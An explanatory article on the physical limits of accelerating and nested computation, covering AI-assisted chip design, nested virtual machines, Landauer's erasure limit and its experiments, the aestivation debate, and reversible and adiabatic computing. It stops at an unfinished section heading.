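# Physical limits on accelerating and nested computation: energy, heat and the speed of light

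## Accelerating computation, nested computation and the units used to measure them

Every computer is a physical object that uses energy, gives off heat and passes signals between its parts no faster than light. These facts restrict what any computer can do, and they matter most for two kinds of computation that seem to have no upper limit. In accelerating computation, each step makes the next step faster. In nested computation, a computer simulates a world containing computers, which simulate further worlds.

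In theory, accelerating and nested computation have no limit. If each step took half as long as the one before, infinitely many steps would fit into a finite time. If a simulated computer were as good as a real one, it could simulate another computer, which could simulate another, and so on without end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that people may already live inside such a simulation. Modest versions of both ideas work today.

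### Chips that help to design chips

Nvidia has to redraw its library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells, the small circuit blocks that make up its chips, for each new manufacturing process. This used to take eight people around ten months. According to SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims AI Made This 10-Month Job Accomplishable In One Night*, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally said in 2026 that a program called NVCell now does it overnight on a single graphics processor (GPU), with better results. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a similar loop at Google, where a coding agent regularly helps to optimise the next generation of TPUs, the company's own AI chips, and has proposed a circuit that was built into the chips.

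OpenAI used its models to help design its first chip, Jalapeño, and went from the first circuit code to a design ready for manufacture in nine months. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, put the usual time at 18 months to two years. More recently, OpenAI has claimed improvements of up to 14% in the power, performance and area of AMD's flagship GPU design, which it describes as roughly a year of progress in under five months.

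These are the companies' own figures, and the loop is still only partly automated. Human engineers still choose the architecture and make the fundamental design decisions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. Total development time also shortens less than the fastest steps do. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) puts the time from initial architecture to first chip at just under 20 months.

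### A virtual machine inside a virtual machine

A virtual machine is a program that behaves like a complete computer, so a second operating system can run inside it. Google Cloud lets customers run one virtual machine inside another. The physical computer is level 0, the customer's virtual machine is level 1, and the machine inside that is level 2. One use is testing a new program on many operating systems at once.

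The inner machine runs slower. Google Cloud warns that performance may drop by 10% or more on work that mainly uses the processor, and possibly by more on work that mainly moves data in and out. An early implementation, *The turtles project*, came within 6–8% of the speed of a single virtual machine on common workloads. *Operating the Cloud from Inside Out* (2013) found a much larger slowdown when 64 simulated users sent requests to a web application. Responses took 17% longer at level 1 than on the bare machine, and 52% longer at level 2 than at level 1, which makes level 2 about 78% slower to respond than the bare machine. Web servers and databases move a lot of data, which probably explains part of the gap between these results.

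Guri (2025), in *On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor*, argues that better engineering cannot eliminate the overhead of a hypervisor, the program that creates and runs virtual machines. A perfect hypervisor would add no overhead, and no program inside it could distinguish it from a bare machine. It would have to let a program start a second copy of the hypervisor inside the first, because a bare machine would allow that, and the second copy would have to allow a third. Every copy uses some memory. If each needs one gigabyte and the machine has 64, the sixty-fifth copy either fails to start or starts only because the hypervisor compresses memory, which takes time. A program inside could detect the failure or the delay, so the hypervisor would not be perfect. The result is modest, since the proof assumes that each copy uses memory and does not quantify the overhead.

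Small losses of speed still compound with depth. At a loss of 10% per level, a program ten levels down would run at about a third of full speed. Virtual machines lose relatively little speed because the physical chip carries out many of the inner machine's instructions directly. Direct execution isn't possible where a simulated world's physics differs from what the chip does natively. The computer that runs a simulation is its host, and the overhead is the number of host operations per simulated operation. The overhead is about 1.1 for a virtual machine that loses 10% of its speed, but it could be enormous for a simulated world.

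### The units

A bit is a unit of information with two possible values, 0 and 1. Jalapeño can use 232 gigabytes of memory, or about 1.9 trillion bits.

An operation is one elementary step of a computer. In AI the usual measure is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers. Infobae gives Jalapeño's top speed as 13.4 petaflops, or 13.4 million billion FLOP per second. A person doing one sum every second would need about 425 million years to do as many operations as Jalapeño does in one second at that speed. That top speed is for 4-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen values. Arithmetic on longer numbers takes more computing resources, so FLOP counts are comparable only at the same precision.

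The joule measures energy, and the watt measures the rate of using it. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a 1-watt bulb, which uses one joule per second. Dividing operations by energy gives FLOP per joule (FLOP/J), the measure of efficiency that matters most for the energy limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note on how much room AI has left to grow, puts present chips at about 10^13 FLOP/J, or ten trillion operations per joule.

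Temperature can also be expressed as an energy. The atoms in any warm object move randomly with a typical energy of kT, where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and k is the Boltzmann constant. The international standards bureau, BIPM, fixes k at exactly 1.380649 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin in *SI unit*. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, kT is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. This is the natural unit for measuring the energy used in computing, because a signal much weaker than kT is lost in the atoms' random motion. At today's 10^13 FLOP/J, one FLOP uses about 24 million times kT.

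Numbers this far apart are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so two OOMs are a factor of a hundred. A long stride is about a metre, and the Earth's diameter is about seven OOMs larger.

Serial steps must be done one after another, while parallel steps can be done at the same time. Drawing Nvidia's cells is largely parallel work, so eighty people might have finished in one month what took eight people ten. Testing a chip is a serial step because the factory must make the chip first. Suppose a 24-month chip project has a ten-month step that holds up everything after it, and a program cuts that step to one night. The step is then about 300 times faster, but the project still takes about 14 months, which makes it only 1.7 times faster.

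### Hard limits, effective limits and present engineering

People use the word "limit" for several different things, and for energy per calculation their values can be far apart. The 10^13 FLOP/J of present chips is an engineering limit, which depends on what manufacturers currently know how to make at a price customers will pay, and it changes every year.

An effective limit is the level at which a given kind of technology stops improving. Forethought uses an estimate from the research group Epoch that chips of the current kind could become about 200 times more efficient, a little over two orders of magnitude. A new kind of device can raise an effective limit, as jet engines took aircraft past the speeds that propellers could reach. Estimates of effective limits therefore depend on engineering judgement and can be too high or too low.

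The Landauer limit is the least heat that erasing one bit can release, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. It is a hard limit, meaning that it follows from accepted physics and holds for any technology. Forethought converts it into a limit on arithmetic by assuming roughly ten erased bits per FLOP, which gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above present chips. The figure of ten bits is a rough estimate. The limit covers only operations that erase information, so a computer that avoided erasure could in principle exceed it.

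### When a limit binds

A limit binds when it changes the course of events before some other constraint does. One test is whether removing the limit would change anything in the period of interest. For example, a legal limit of 120 kilometres an hour does not bind a car that can only reach 90, because abolishing the limit would not get the driver home any sooner. The same limit would bind if the car had an engine strong enough to exceed 120.

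Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compared the time a signal needs to cross a computer with the time the computer needs for one step. In a standard microprocessor of the day, the crossing took between a hundredth and a thousandth of a step, so the speed of light barely limited computation within a chip. Sandberg noted that signal delay was already a growing problem.

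The Bekenstein bound, which caps the information that a region of given size and energy can hold, is a more extreme case. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, Sandberg's formula gives about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. He also derives a tighter bound of about 2 × 10^31 bits, some eleven orders of magnitude lower, by treating the same energy as a gas of light particles in one litre. Memory built from individual molecules would hold around 5 × 10^24 bits per litre, based on a density he takes from the nanotechnology literature, so the Bekenstein bound would not constrain its design.

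A limit that has little effect at first can quickly become the main constraint. When the first Jalapeño chips came back from the factory, a test program for attention, a central calculation in language models, ran at 0.31% of the chip's theoretical top speed. OpenAI's models then spent about 40 hours rewriting the software and raised this to 88.94%, according to Infobae. The chip's top speed was initially irrelevant because the software wasted nearly all of the chip's capacity. After the rewrite, the program could run at most another 12% faster, and any further gain would require a different calculation or a different chip.

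### Limits that pull against each other

Sandberg's study was an early attempt to treat density, speed, delay and energy together. Easing one of these limits can worsen another. Making a computer smaller shortens its delays, but a small, dense machine is hard to cool. Spreading it out gives the heat more surface to leave from but lengthens every delay. Since there are limits to how small and fast a single processor can become, Sandberg concluded that very powerful computers have to rely on many elements working in parallel, as the brain does.

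Sandberg worked through the consequences for three imaginary machines. One of them, "Zeus", is a ball of diamond-like material 9,000 kilometres in radius and 1.8 times as heavy as the Earth. This is close to the maximum size, because a diamond structure much above 9,700 kilometres in radius would collapse under its own weight. Its switches change state in about a trillionth of a second, so a message between distant parts takes some 40 billion switching times to arrive. Zeus runs at 4 kelvins so that erasing bits takes little energy, but an object that cold radiates only about 10 billion watts of heat, roughly the output of ten large power stations. It therefore consists mainly of circuits that avoid erasing bits, since otherwise it could use only a tiny part of its capacity. Sandberg left aside the limits from software and mathematics, which he thought might be harder to overcome than the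 physical ones.

### Takeoff and its three routes

In discussions of AI, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The accelerating loop is what could make that period short, if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Forethought separates three routes:

- better software, which includes training methods, training data and ways of using computing power while a model runs;
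- better chips, which do more operations per joule;
- more chips, which AI and robots could help to build.

Forethought measures progress in chip quantity, chip quality and software as effective compute, which is the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Because the gains multiply, ten times as many chips, each ten times as good, running software ten times as efficient, would give a thousandfold increase, or three orders of magnitude (OOMs).

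Physical limits constrain these three routes to different degrees. Better chips move closer to the Landauer limit. More chips need more power, all of which becomes heat that has to be removed. Better software uses the same energy per operation but needs fewer operations for a given result, so energy limits constrain it least. Software can also improve fastest: rewriting Jalapeño's test program took 40 hours, while the chip itself took most of two years. Forethought, which presents its estimates as rough, expects that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress on any of the three routes long before a physical limit does.

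## The minimum energy needed to erase a bit

In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a computer at a given temperature has to give off heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, answered in 1961 that it does whenever it throws information away, as the review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* recounts (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025). This is Landauer's principle. The Landauer limit, which is the minimum heat released per erased bit, follows from the second law of thermodynamics.

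### From two possible states to one

Suppose a memory holds one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and sits in surroundings at temperature T. Erasing the bit means resetting it to 0 whatever it was before. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the cost in a few steps:

1. Entropy measures how many states a system might be in. For N equally likely states it is k ln N, where k is the Boltzmann constant and ln the natural logarithm. The unknown bit has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2.
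2. After the reset only one state is possible. Since ln 1 is zero, the memory's entropy has fallen by k ln 2.
3. By the second law, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Heat Q flowing into a large body at temperature T raises its entropy by Q/T. Therefore Q/T must be at least k ln 2, and Q must be at least kT ln 2.

Since ln 2 is about 0.693, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit at 300 kelvins. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Erasing all 232 gigabytes of memory available to OpenAI's Jalapeño chip would need to release only about five billionths of a joule.

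Erasing a bit requires a minimum amount of energy, but keeping it in memory, even for years, does not. *Information Is Not Physical* (2026) uses this point to argue against the common view that information is itself a form of energy.

Computers also erase information when they calculate. An operation erases information when its output doesn't determine its input. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. If all four pairs are equally likely and the gate discards them, the output keeps about 0.81 bits of the original two. Erasing the other 1.19 bits releases at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature. A computer that kept enough information to undo every step would not have to release this heat.

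### Maxwell's demon

Landauer's principle also settled an old puzzle about the second law. De Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves (2025), in *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*, explain the puzzle with an imaginary engine that Leo Szilard described in 1929. A chamber contains a single gas molecule at the temperature of its surroundings. A tiny being, called the "demon", finds out which half the molecule is in, slides a wall into the middle, and lets the molecule push the wall to the other end. The push yields kT ln 2 of work, and heat from the surroundings replaces the energy the molecule loses. By repeating the cycle, the demon could turn heat from a single source entirely into work, which the second law forbids.

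For a while physicists suspected that the measurement had to dissipate energy. In 1982 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that in principle it need not. But the demon has to record which half the molecule was in, and it must clear that record before the next cycle. Clearing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, which uses up the whole gain. If anyone found a way to erase a bit with less energy, they could build an engine that ran on heat from the air alone.

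### Tests with a single particle

For about fifty years nobody could test the principle, because 10^-21 joules is too little heat to measure directly. Physicists then found they could calculate the heat from the path of a single particle and the forces acting on it.

The first test, in 2012, used a glass bead two micrometres across in water, and Bérut and colleagues describe it in full in their 2015 paper. A laser beam jumped 10,000 times a second between two points about a micrometre apart, creating two wells where the bead could rest. The left well stood for 0 and the right well for 1. At full laser power the barrier between them was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would cross it unaided only about once in 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, the physicists lowered the barrier to about 2.2 kT, moved the water so that its drag pushed the bead to the left, and raised the barrier again. They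 used the same procedure whichever well the bead started in, and repeated it several hundred times at each setting.

The bead released less heat when the push lasted longer. Extrapolating to an infinitely slow push gave 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.693 kT. The bead ended in the correct well at most about 95% of the time, partly because it could hop back before the barrier was up again. Bérut and colleagues therefore averaged the heat over successful runs only, to approximate a perfect erasure.

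Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, did not need this correction. Every hundredth of a second, a camera located a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide. A computer then calculated the force the particle would feel in a pair of wells of the chosen shape, and electrodes applied that force. With a barrier of 13 kT between the wells, accidental hops were too rare to matter and the erasure was complete. In the slow limit, erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work.

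They also ran a control, which is the best evidence that erasure itself requires energy. They lowered and raised the barrier as before but left out the tilt that drove the particle to one side. The particle ended in either well at random, so two states remained possible and nothing was erased. The work was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT, which is compatible with zero.

These figures cover only the particle and its surroundings. In a 15-second cycle, the experiment's 5-milliwatt laser alone emitted more than 10^19 times as much energy as the erasure needed. Leaving the laser out is fair when testing a principle about the memory itself, but neither apparatus shows how to build an efficient computer. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) lists further tests, including one on a single atom. In another, electric charge moved through a resistor without erasing anything, and the energy given off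 was much less than kT ln 2.

### Claims of erasure below the limit

Some authors, including physicists, remain sceptical of Landauer's principle. One weakness is that the derivation assumes the second law, so it cannot independently prove that Maxwell's demon cannot violate that law. This matters more to the philosophy of physics than to computer design, where the second law is a very safe assumption. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, however, argues that the principle follows rigorously from statistical physics and that the experiments only add reassurance.

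Several experiments have nevertheless recorded erasures that used less energy than kT ln 2. The simplest cases come from random motion. In some of Jun and colleagues' cycles, the water randomly pushed the particle in the right direction, so the work was below the limit and occasionally even negative. The limit applies to the average work over many cycles, which stayed above kT ln 2.

Incomplete erasure also costs less. If the memory ends in the correct state with probability p, the minimum falls to

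kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

The minimum is 0.49 kT at 95% success and 0.19 kT at 80%. In one slow series by Bérut and colleagues, the bead ended in the correct well about 80% of the time and released 0.26 kT of heat on average. That is far below the 0.693 kT minimum for a fully reliable erasure, but above the 0.19 kT minimum for 80% success.

In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (Dago and Bellon, 2026), the memory is a tiny vibrating beam, and the bit depends on which side of the centre the beam is on. An electronic circuit pulls the beam towards one side or the other, and normally switches sides when the beam crosses the centre. Dago and Bellon delayed the switch until the beam was slightly past the centre. Each late switch took some energy out of the beam and cooled its motion below the temperature of the surrounding air. Erasing a bit then took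 78% of the Landauer limit on average.

To switch late, the circuit has to store which side the beam came from, which makes it a Maxwell's demon. The 78% leaves out the energy needed to clear that memory, so Dago and Bellon don't claim to have broken the limit. They point out that if the circuit waited long enough, the beam would stay in its original well until the wells merged, and the measured work would be zero. The circuit would still hold the bit, though, and erasing it there would take exactly kT ln 2.

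Some theoretical proposals involve erasing a bit in surroundings that are out of equilibrium, which could in principle reduce the measured energy use to zero. Such surroundings must first be prepared, much as a battery must be charged, and a complete account would have to include the resources used to prepare them.

### Why fast erasure costs more

A memory reaches the Landauer limit only if the erasure is infinitely slow. For a bead in water, this is because of friction: the drag on the bead is proportional to its speed, so moving it a distance d in a time τ means pushing against a force of γd/τ, where γ measures the friction. Energy is force times distance, so the move wastes γd²/τ, which doubles if the time is halved.

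In a real erasure the bead can start anywhere in either well, so there is no single distance. Oikawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport*, handle this with a piece of mathematics that began in 1781 as a problem about moving a pile of sand as cheaply as possible. The bead's possible positions form two piles of probability, and erasure has to rearrange them into one. The least work W that can do this in a time τ is

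W ≥ kT ln 2 + γD²/τ,

where D² is the smallest possible average of the squared distance that the probability has to move. In the cheapest rearrangement every grain travels at a constant speed and none overtakes another, so that what starts furthest left ends furthest left.

Oikawa and colleagues built a laser trap that could shape the wells precisely enough to follow this plan. They used glass beads half a micrometre across and repeated the erasure more than 5,000 times in each run. At every speed they tried, the work matched the theoretical minimum for that speed within the error bars. The bead ended in the correct state 98.4% of the time. The 1.6% chance of error leaves some uncertainty about the bit, so each erasure counts as erasing 0.88 of a bit.

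They then deliberately left some of the probability in the wrong well, which made the erasure less accurate and reduced the work required. Erasing a bit faster or more reliably therefore takes more energy.

The extra energy depends partly on how well the designer can control the memory. *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the minimum work for very fast erasure when only simple adjustments are possible, such as tilting the wells and changing the barrier. As the required success rate approaches 100%, this minimum is up to twice the minimum with full control, because simple adjustments move all of the probability when only half of it needs to move. The minimum also depends on the required accuracy. In the simplest case the paper treats, a particle in a single bowl-shaped well, raising the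 success rate from 90% to 99.9% increases the minimum work by about 46%.

The extra energy needed to erase a bit quickly varies widely between devices. For the 2012 bead, it was about 8 kT divided by the duration of the push in seconds, so a ten-second push added 0.8 kT, more than the Landauer limit itself. A vibrating beam in air meets much less friction. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (Barros, Whitelam and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of such a beam, which imply an extra energy of about 0.004 kT divided by the time in seconds, some 2,000 times less than for the bead.

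The pattern changes when the erasure takes less than about two milliseconds, the time the beam needs to pass its heat to the surroundings. The beam then warms up. In the ideal case its temperature doubles, and the part of the minimum that doesn't depend on speed rises by 44%, from kT ln 2 to kT. But the total work grows more slowly with speed than in the slow experiments, so extrapolating from them would overestimate the energy a fast device needs.

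Barros and colleagues found their fast procedures with a learning algorithm that improved them by trial and selection. At speeds where a simple procedure failed completely, the learned ones put the beam in the wrong state only 0.1% to 1% of the time. That is a good result for a vibrating beam, but a processor with the same error rate would make millions of mistakes a second and be unusable.

### Why refrigeration doesn't help on Earth

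Cooling a computer lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, because the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature. At 4 kelvins, an erasure has to release only 3.8 × 10^-23 joules, 75 times less than at room temperature. But on Earth that heat ends up in surroundings at about 300 kelvins, which makes it harder to save energy this way.

The cost of moving it follows from the same reasoning that the engineer Sadi Carnot's formula expresses for engines. Heat Q leaving a computer at a cold temperature T_c carries entropy Q/T_c. A refrigerator has to pass at least that much entropy on to the room at the higher temperature T_h, so it must release at least Q × T_h/T_c there. Energy is conserved, so the difference has to come from the refrigerator's power supply:

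W = Q (T_h/T_c − 1).

An erasure at the limit releases heat Q = kT_c ln 2. Adding the refrigerator's work gives a total of kT_h ln 2, which doesn't depend on the cold temperature. In the 4-kelvin example, the refrigerator needs at least 74 times as much energy as the erasure, and together they use at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, the same as the room-temperature limit. Real refrigerators are less efficient than Carnot's ideal, so the cooled computer would use more energy than this limit.

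Cooling can still save energy in a machine that wastes far more than the limit, if its cold parts waste a smaller multiple of kT. But it can't bring the total, including the refrigerator's energy, below the limit set by the temperature of the surroundings. A computer in deep space has colder surroundings and can radiate its heat away without a refrigerator, which is why running Sandberg's planet-sized computer, Zeus, at 4 kelvin would save energy.

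### Waiting for a colder universe

The cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, is now at about 2.7 kelvins and cools as the universe expands. In about a trillion years, it should level off near 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvins.

| Where the heat goes | Temperature | Least heat per erased bit | Erasures per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A room on Earth | 300 K | 2.9 × 10^-21 J | 3.5 × 10^20 |
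| The cosmic background today | 2.7 K | 2.6 × 10^-23 J | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| The cosmic background in the far future | 2.7 × 10^-30 K | 2.6 × 10^-53 J | 3.9 × 10^52 |

A joule saved until then would apparently erase 10^30 times as many bits as a joule spent today. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković used this to propose an explanation for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that people see no sign of aliens in a universe that seems to have had plenty of room and time for them. They suggested that advanced civilisations may have gathered their resources and may now be waiting for the universe to cool. They called this aestivation, the term for animals sleeping through a hot summer. Even computers that avoid erasure would benefit from waiting, because they make occasional errors, and correcting an error means erasing bits.

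Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) objected in their *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. This is the same Bennett who showed in 1982 that measurement could be done without dissipating energy. They accept Landauer's principle but argue that a civilisation should measure its resources in negentropy rather than energy, because erasure uses up negentropy. Negentropy is the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of the maximum it could have with the same energy. Erasing one bit of information uses one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of the background.

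Their example is a civilisation with two bodies of matter, one hotter than the other. Heat flowing from the hot body to the cold one drives an ideal engine, which powers a machine that erases bits and puts their entropy into the cold body. This can continue until the two bodies reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends only on how far the bodies were from equilibrium at the start. None of the entropy goes into the cosmic background, so the background's temperature makes no difference and the civilisation gains nothing by waiting for it to fall.

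According to Bennett and colleagues, the original argument wrongly assumed that a civilisation's stores can supply work but can't absorb entropy. All the entropy would then have to go into the background, and a colder background would help. The 2017 paper noted that a civilisation could erase bits using something other than energy, such as particles with aligned spins, but it assumed that making such a store would take work unless nature provided one. Bennett and colleagues reply that the present universe is full of matter that is out of equilibrium and can absorb entropy.

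Waiting would help only at a much later stage, once a civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had used it until it reached internal equilibrium. If that matter had settled at 300 kelvins, then by Bennett and colleagues' formula the civilisation could erase about ten times as many bits by waiting for the background to fall from 3 kelvins to 0.3. Until then, it would do better to take control of more matter. It could even enclose some of the background radiation in an insulated box and use that as another place to put entropy.

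The reply seems right about the thermodynamics, and it removes the reason for a civilisation to be dormant now. It is less informative about the distant future, because Bennett and colleagues treat the background as an unlimited body with a falling temperature and leave out the expansion of space and the thinning of the radiation. They also note that insulation has limits and that a computer would exchange heat with the thinning radiation more and more slowly. They consider it unclear whether waiting would help even in the distant future under a more realistic model.

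## Reversible computers, which avoid the erasure cost

The Landauer limit, kT ln 2 per bit, applies only to operations that erase information. In reversible computing every step has an inverse, so the computer never has to erase a bit. Landauer considered this possibility but thought it useless, because the computer's memory would fill up with information it could not erase. Charles Bennett solved that problem about a decade later, as Earley recounts in *Engines of Parsimony* (2020). The harder remaining problem is that a reversible computer saves energy only if it runs slowly.

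### Gates that keep their inputs

IEEE's *Reversible Computing* calls a computation reversible if every output could have come from only one input. An AND gate fails this test and loses information, because three pairs of inputs give 0:

| A | B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves A and B as they are, and flips C if A and B are both 1:

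| A, B, C before | A, B, C after |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

Each of the eight outputs appears exactly once, so the output determines the input. Applying the gate a second time restores the original bits.

If C starts as 0, it ends as A AND B. If A and B are both 1, the gate flips C, which is a NOT. AND and NOT are enough to build any logic circuit, so Toffoli gates are too. A Toffoli gate can also copy a bit. If A is 1 and C starts as 0, C ends up equal to B.

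But each AND now needs a fresh bit set to 0, so a long program fills an enormous number of bits with intermediate results. Resetting those bits in the ordinary way would erase those results.

### Compute, copy, run backwards

Bennett's solution, which Works in Progress traces to a 1973 paper, was to compute the answer, copy it and then run the computation backwards. Suppose a circuit has to find A AND B AND C, and has three spare bits, X, Y and Z, all set to 0:

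1. Put A AND B into X.
2. Put X AND C into Y, which now holds the answer.
3. Copy Y into Z.
4. Repeat step 2, which returns Y to 0.
5. Repeat step 1, which returns X to 0.

The circuit ends with its inputs, the answer in Z, and two clean bits ready for the next calculation. It can clear X and Y without erasing them because A, B and C still determine their contents. A circuit this small could skip the copy and leave the answer in Y, but a longer program needs the copy because running backwards would clear the original answer along with the intermediate results.

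The method roughly doubles the number of steps. Memory is a bigger problem, because the computer holds a record of the whole computation when it makes the copy. The memory needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, as *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* notes. If OpenAI's Jalapeño chip kept ten bits for every FLOP at its top speed, it would fill its 232 gigabytes of memory in about 14 millionths of a second.

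### Saving memory with checkpoints

In 1989 Bennett published a version that needs far less memory. It divides the program into segments and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the program's working memory, at the end of some of them. The computer creates a checkpoint by running a segment from the previous checkpoint, and clears it by running the same segment again and using the result to cancel the stored copy. Both actions require the previous checkpoint to be in memory. Computer scientists study this as a game in which a player places and removes pebbles on a row of squares.

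For a program with four segments, the scheme works like this:

| Run | Action | Checkpoints in memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Create 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | Clear 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Create 3 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | Create 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | Clear 3 | 2, 4 |
| 7 | Create 1 again | 1, 2, 4 |
| 8 | Clear 2 | 1, 4 |
| 9 | Clear 1 | 4 |

The computer needs nine runs and never holds more than three checkpoints at once. A simpler method creates all the checkpoints in order and then clears all but the last. According to *An Analysis of Bennett's Pebble Game*, this method takes 2n − 1 runs and n checkpoints for n segments, or seven runs and four checkpoints for the four segments here.

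Saving one checkpoint hardly justifies two extra runs, but the method saves many more checkpoints on longer programs. Each doubling of the program's length triples the number of runs and adds only one checkpoint. A program with 1,024 segments needs 59,049 runs and 11 checkpoints, while the simple method needs 2,047 runs and 1,024 checkpoints. Each run computes a segment, copies the result and reverses the computation, so it takes about twice as long as the segment would on an ordinary computer.

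Dividing the program into more than two parts at each level reduces the extra time but requires more checkpoints. For a program that takes T steps and uses S bits of memory, *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) gives a time proportional to T^(1+ε) and memory proportional to S log T, where ε can be as small as desired but not zero. A reversible computer can also use memory proportional only to S, but its running time may then grow exponentially.

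*Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* identifies memory, rather than time, as the main limitation of Bennett's scheme, and examines how a few erasures could reduce the memory needed. Suppose each segment has a billion steps that would each erase one bit on an ordinary computer, and a checkpoint takes up a million bits. A computer could run each segment reversibly and then erase the previous checkpoint. It would need about a billion bits of working space, but it would erase only a thousandth as many bits and would never have to repeat earlier segments.

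### Why reversible chips switch slowly

Avoiding erasure would by itself save almost no energy in today's chips. One FLOP uses about 24 million kT, and erasing ten bits accounts for only about 7 kT of that. Most of the rest goes to charging and discharging wires and transistors.

A wire with capacitance C stores a 1 as a charge at voltage V. An ordinary chip connects the wire to the full voltage at once. The power supply delivers CV² of energy. Half becomes heat in the circuit's resistance, and half stays in the wire. When the wire goes back to 0, the stored half becomes heat too. Running the clock more slowly doesn't reduce these losses unless the designers also lower the voltage.

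Adiabatic switching raises and lowers the voltage gradually. If the change takes a time τ, the current is CV/τ. A current I flowing through a resistance R for a time τ produces heat I²Rτ, so the loss is

CV² × RC/τ.

If switching takes twice as long, it loses half as much energy. When the voltage falls again, the stored energy flows back to the power supply, which can use it for the next operation. Michael Frank, a pioneer of reversible chips, describes the energy as "sloshing back and forth" in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

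Adiabatic switching also depends on reversible logic. The supply can discharge a wire gently only if it starts at the wire's voltage, so the circuit needs another record of whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. If the circuit has discarded that record, it may connect the wire to the wrong voltage, causing a sudden flow of charge that loses energy as heat. Frank says that neither technique alone can recover a meaningful amount of energy.

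The extra steps in Bennett's methods also lose energy. A program that takes 50 times as many steps saves energy only if it loses less than a fiftieth as much in each step.

### Twice as many chips at half the speed

Halving the clock speed of an ideal adiabatic chip halves the energy lost per operation. The chip also does half as many operations per second, so its power falls to a quarter. Adding a second chip restores the original output at half the original power:

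| Chips | Speed of each | Energy per operation | Total operations per second | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1 | 1/10 |

FirstPrinciples quotes Earley as saying that halving the clock speed reduces the energy by a factor of four. That is correct for the energy per second, but not for the energy per operation.

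Transistors leak a little current all the time, so at a fixed voltage, an operation that takes twice as long leaks twice as much energy. Below some speed, the extra leakage exceeds the energy saved by switching more gradually.

Konopik, Korten and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time parallelizable computing*, extend the argument to any computer with a deadline. In their model, as for a bead in a laser trap, erasing one bit in a time τ takes at least

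kT ln 2 + a/τ,

where a depends on the hardware. A reversible computer avoids the kT ln 2 but still has to pay a/τ.

Suppose a task has N operations and must finish within a time t. A single processor has only t/N for each operation, so the extra energy needed for speed is aN/t per operation, which grows with the size of the task. With N processors, each operation can take the whole time t, and this energy stays at a/t per operation however large the task is. For large tasks, quadrupling the available power lets the serial computer do only about twice as many operations before the deadline, while the parallel one can do four times as many.

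Even a small serial part weakens this advantage. If 1% of a task's million operations are serial, Konopik and colleagues' formula gives an extra energy needed for speed about 120 times higher than for a fully parallel task. If all the operations are serial, it is a million times higher than for the fully parallel task.

From measurements of an Intel processor, they estimate that a is about 10^-20 joule-seconds for present electronics. The lowest measured value they know of, for magnetic molecules at about 1 kelvin, is roughly a billion times smaller. Their extrapolation from the Intel chip suggests that a fully parallel electronic computer that took one second per operation would come within about a factor of ten of the Landauer limit. This seems optimistic for an ordinary chip, which loses the energy stored in its wires however slowly it runs.

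### How large reversible machines scale

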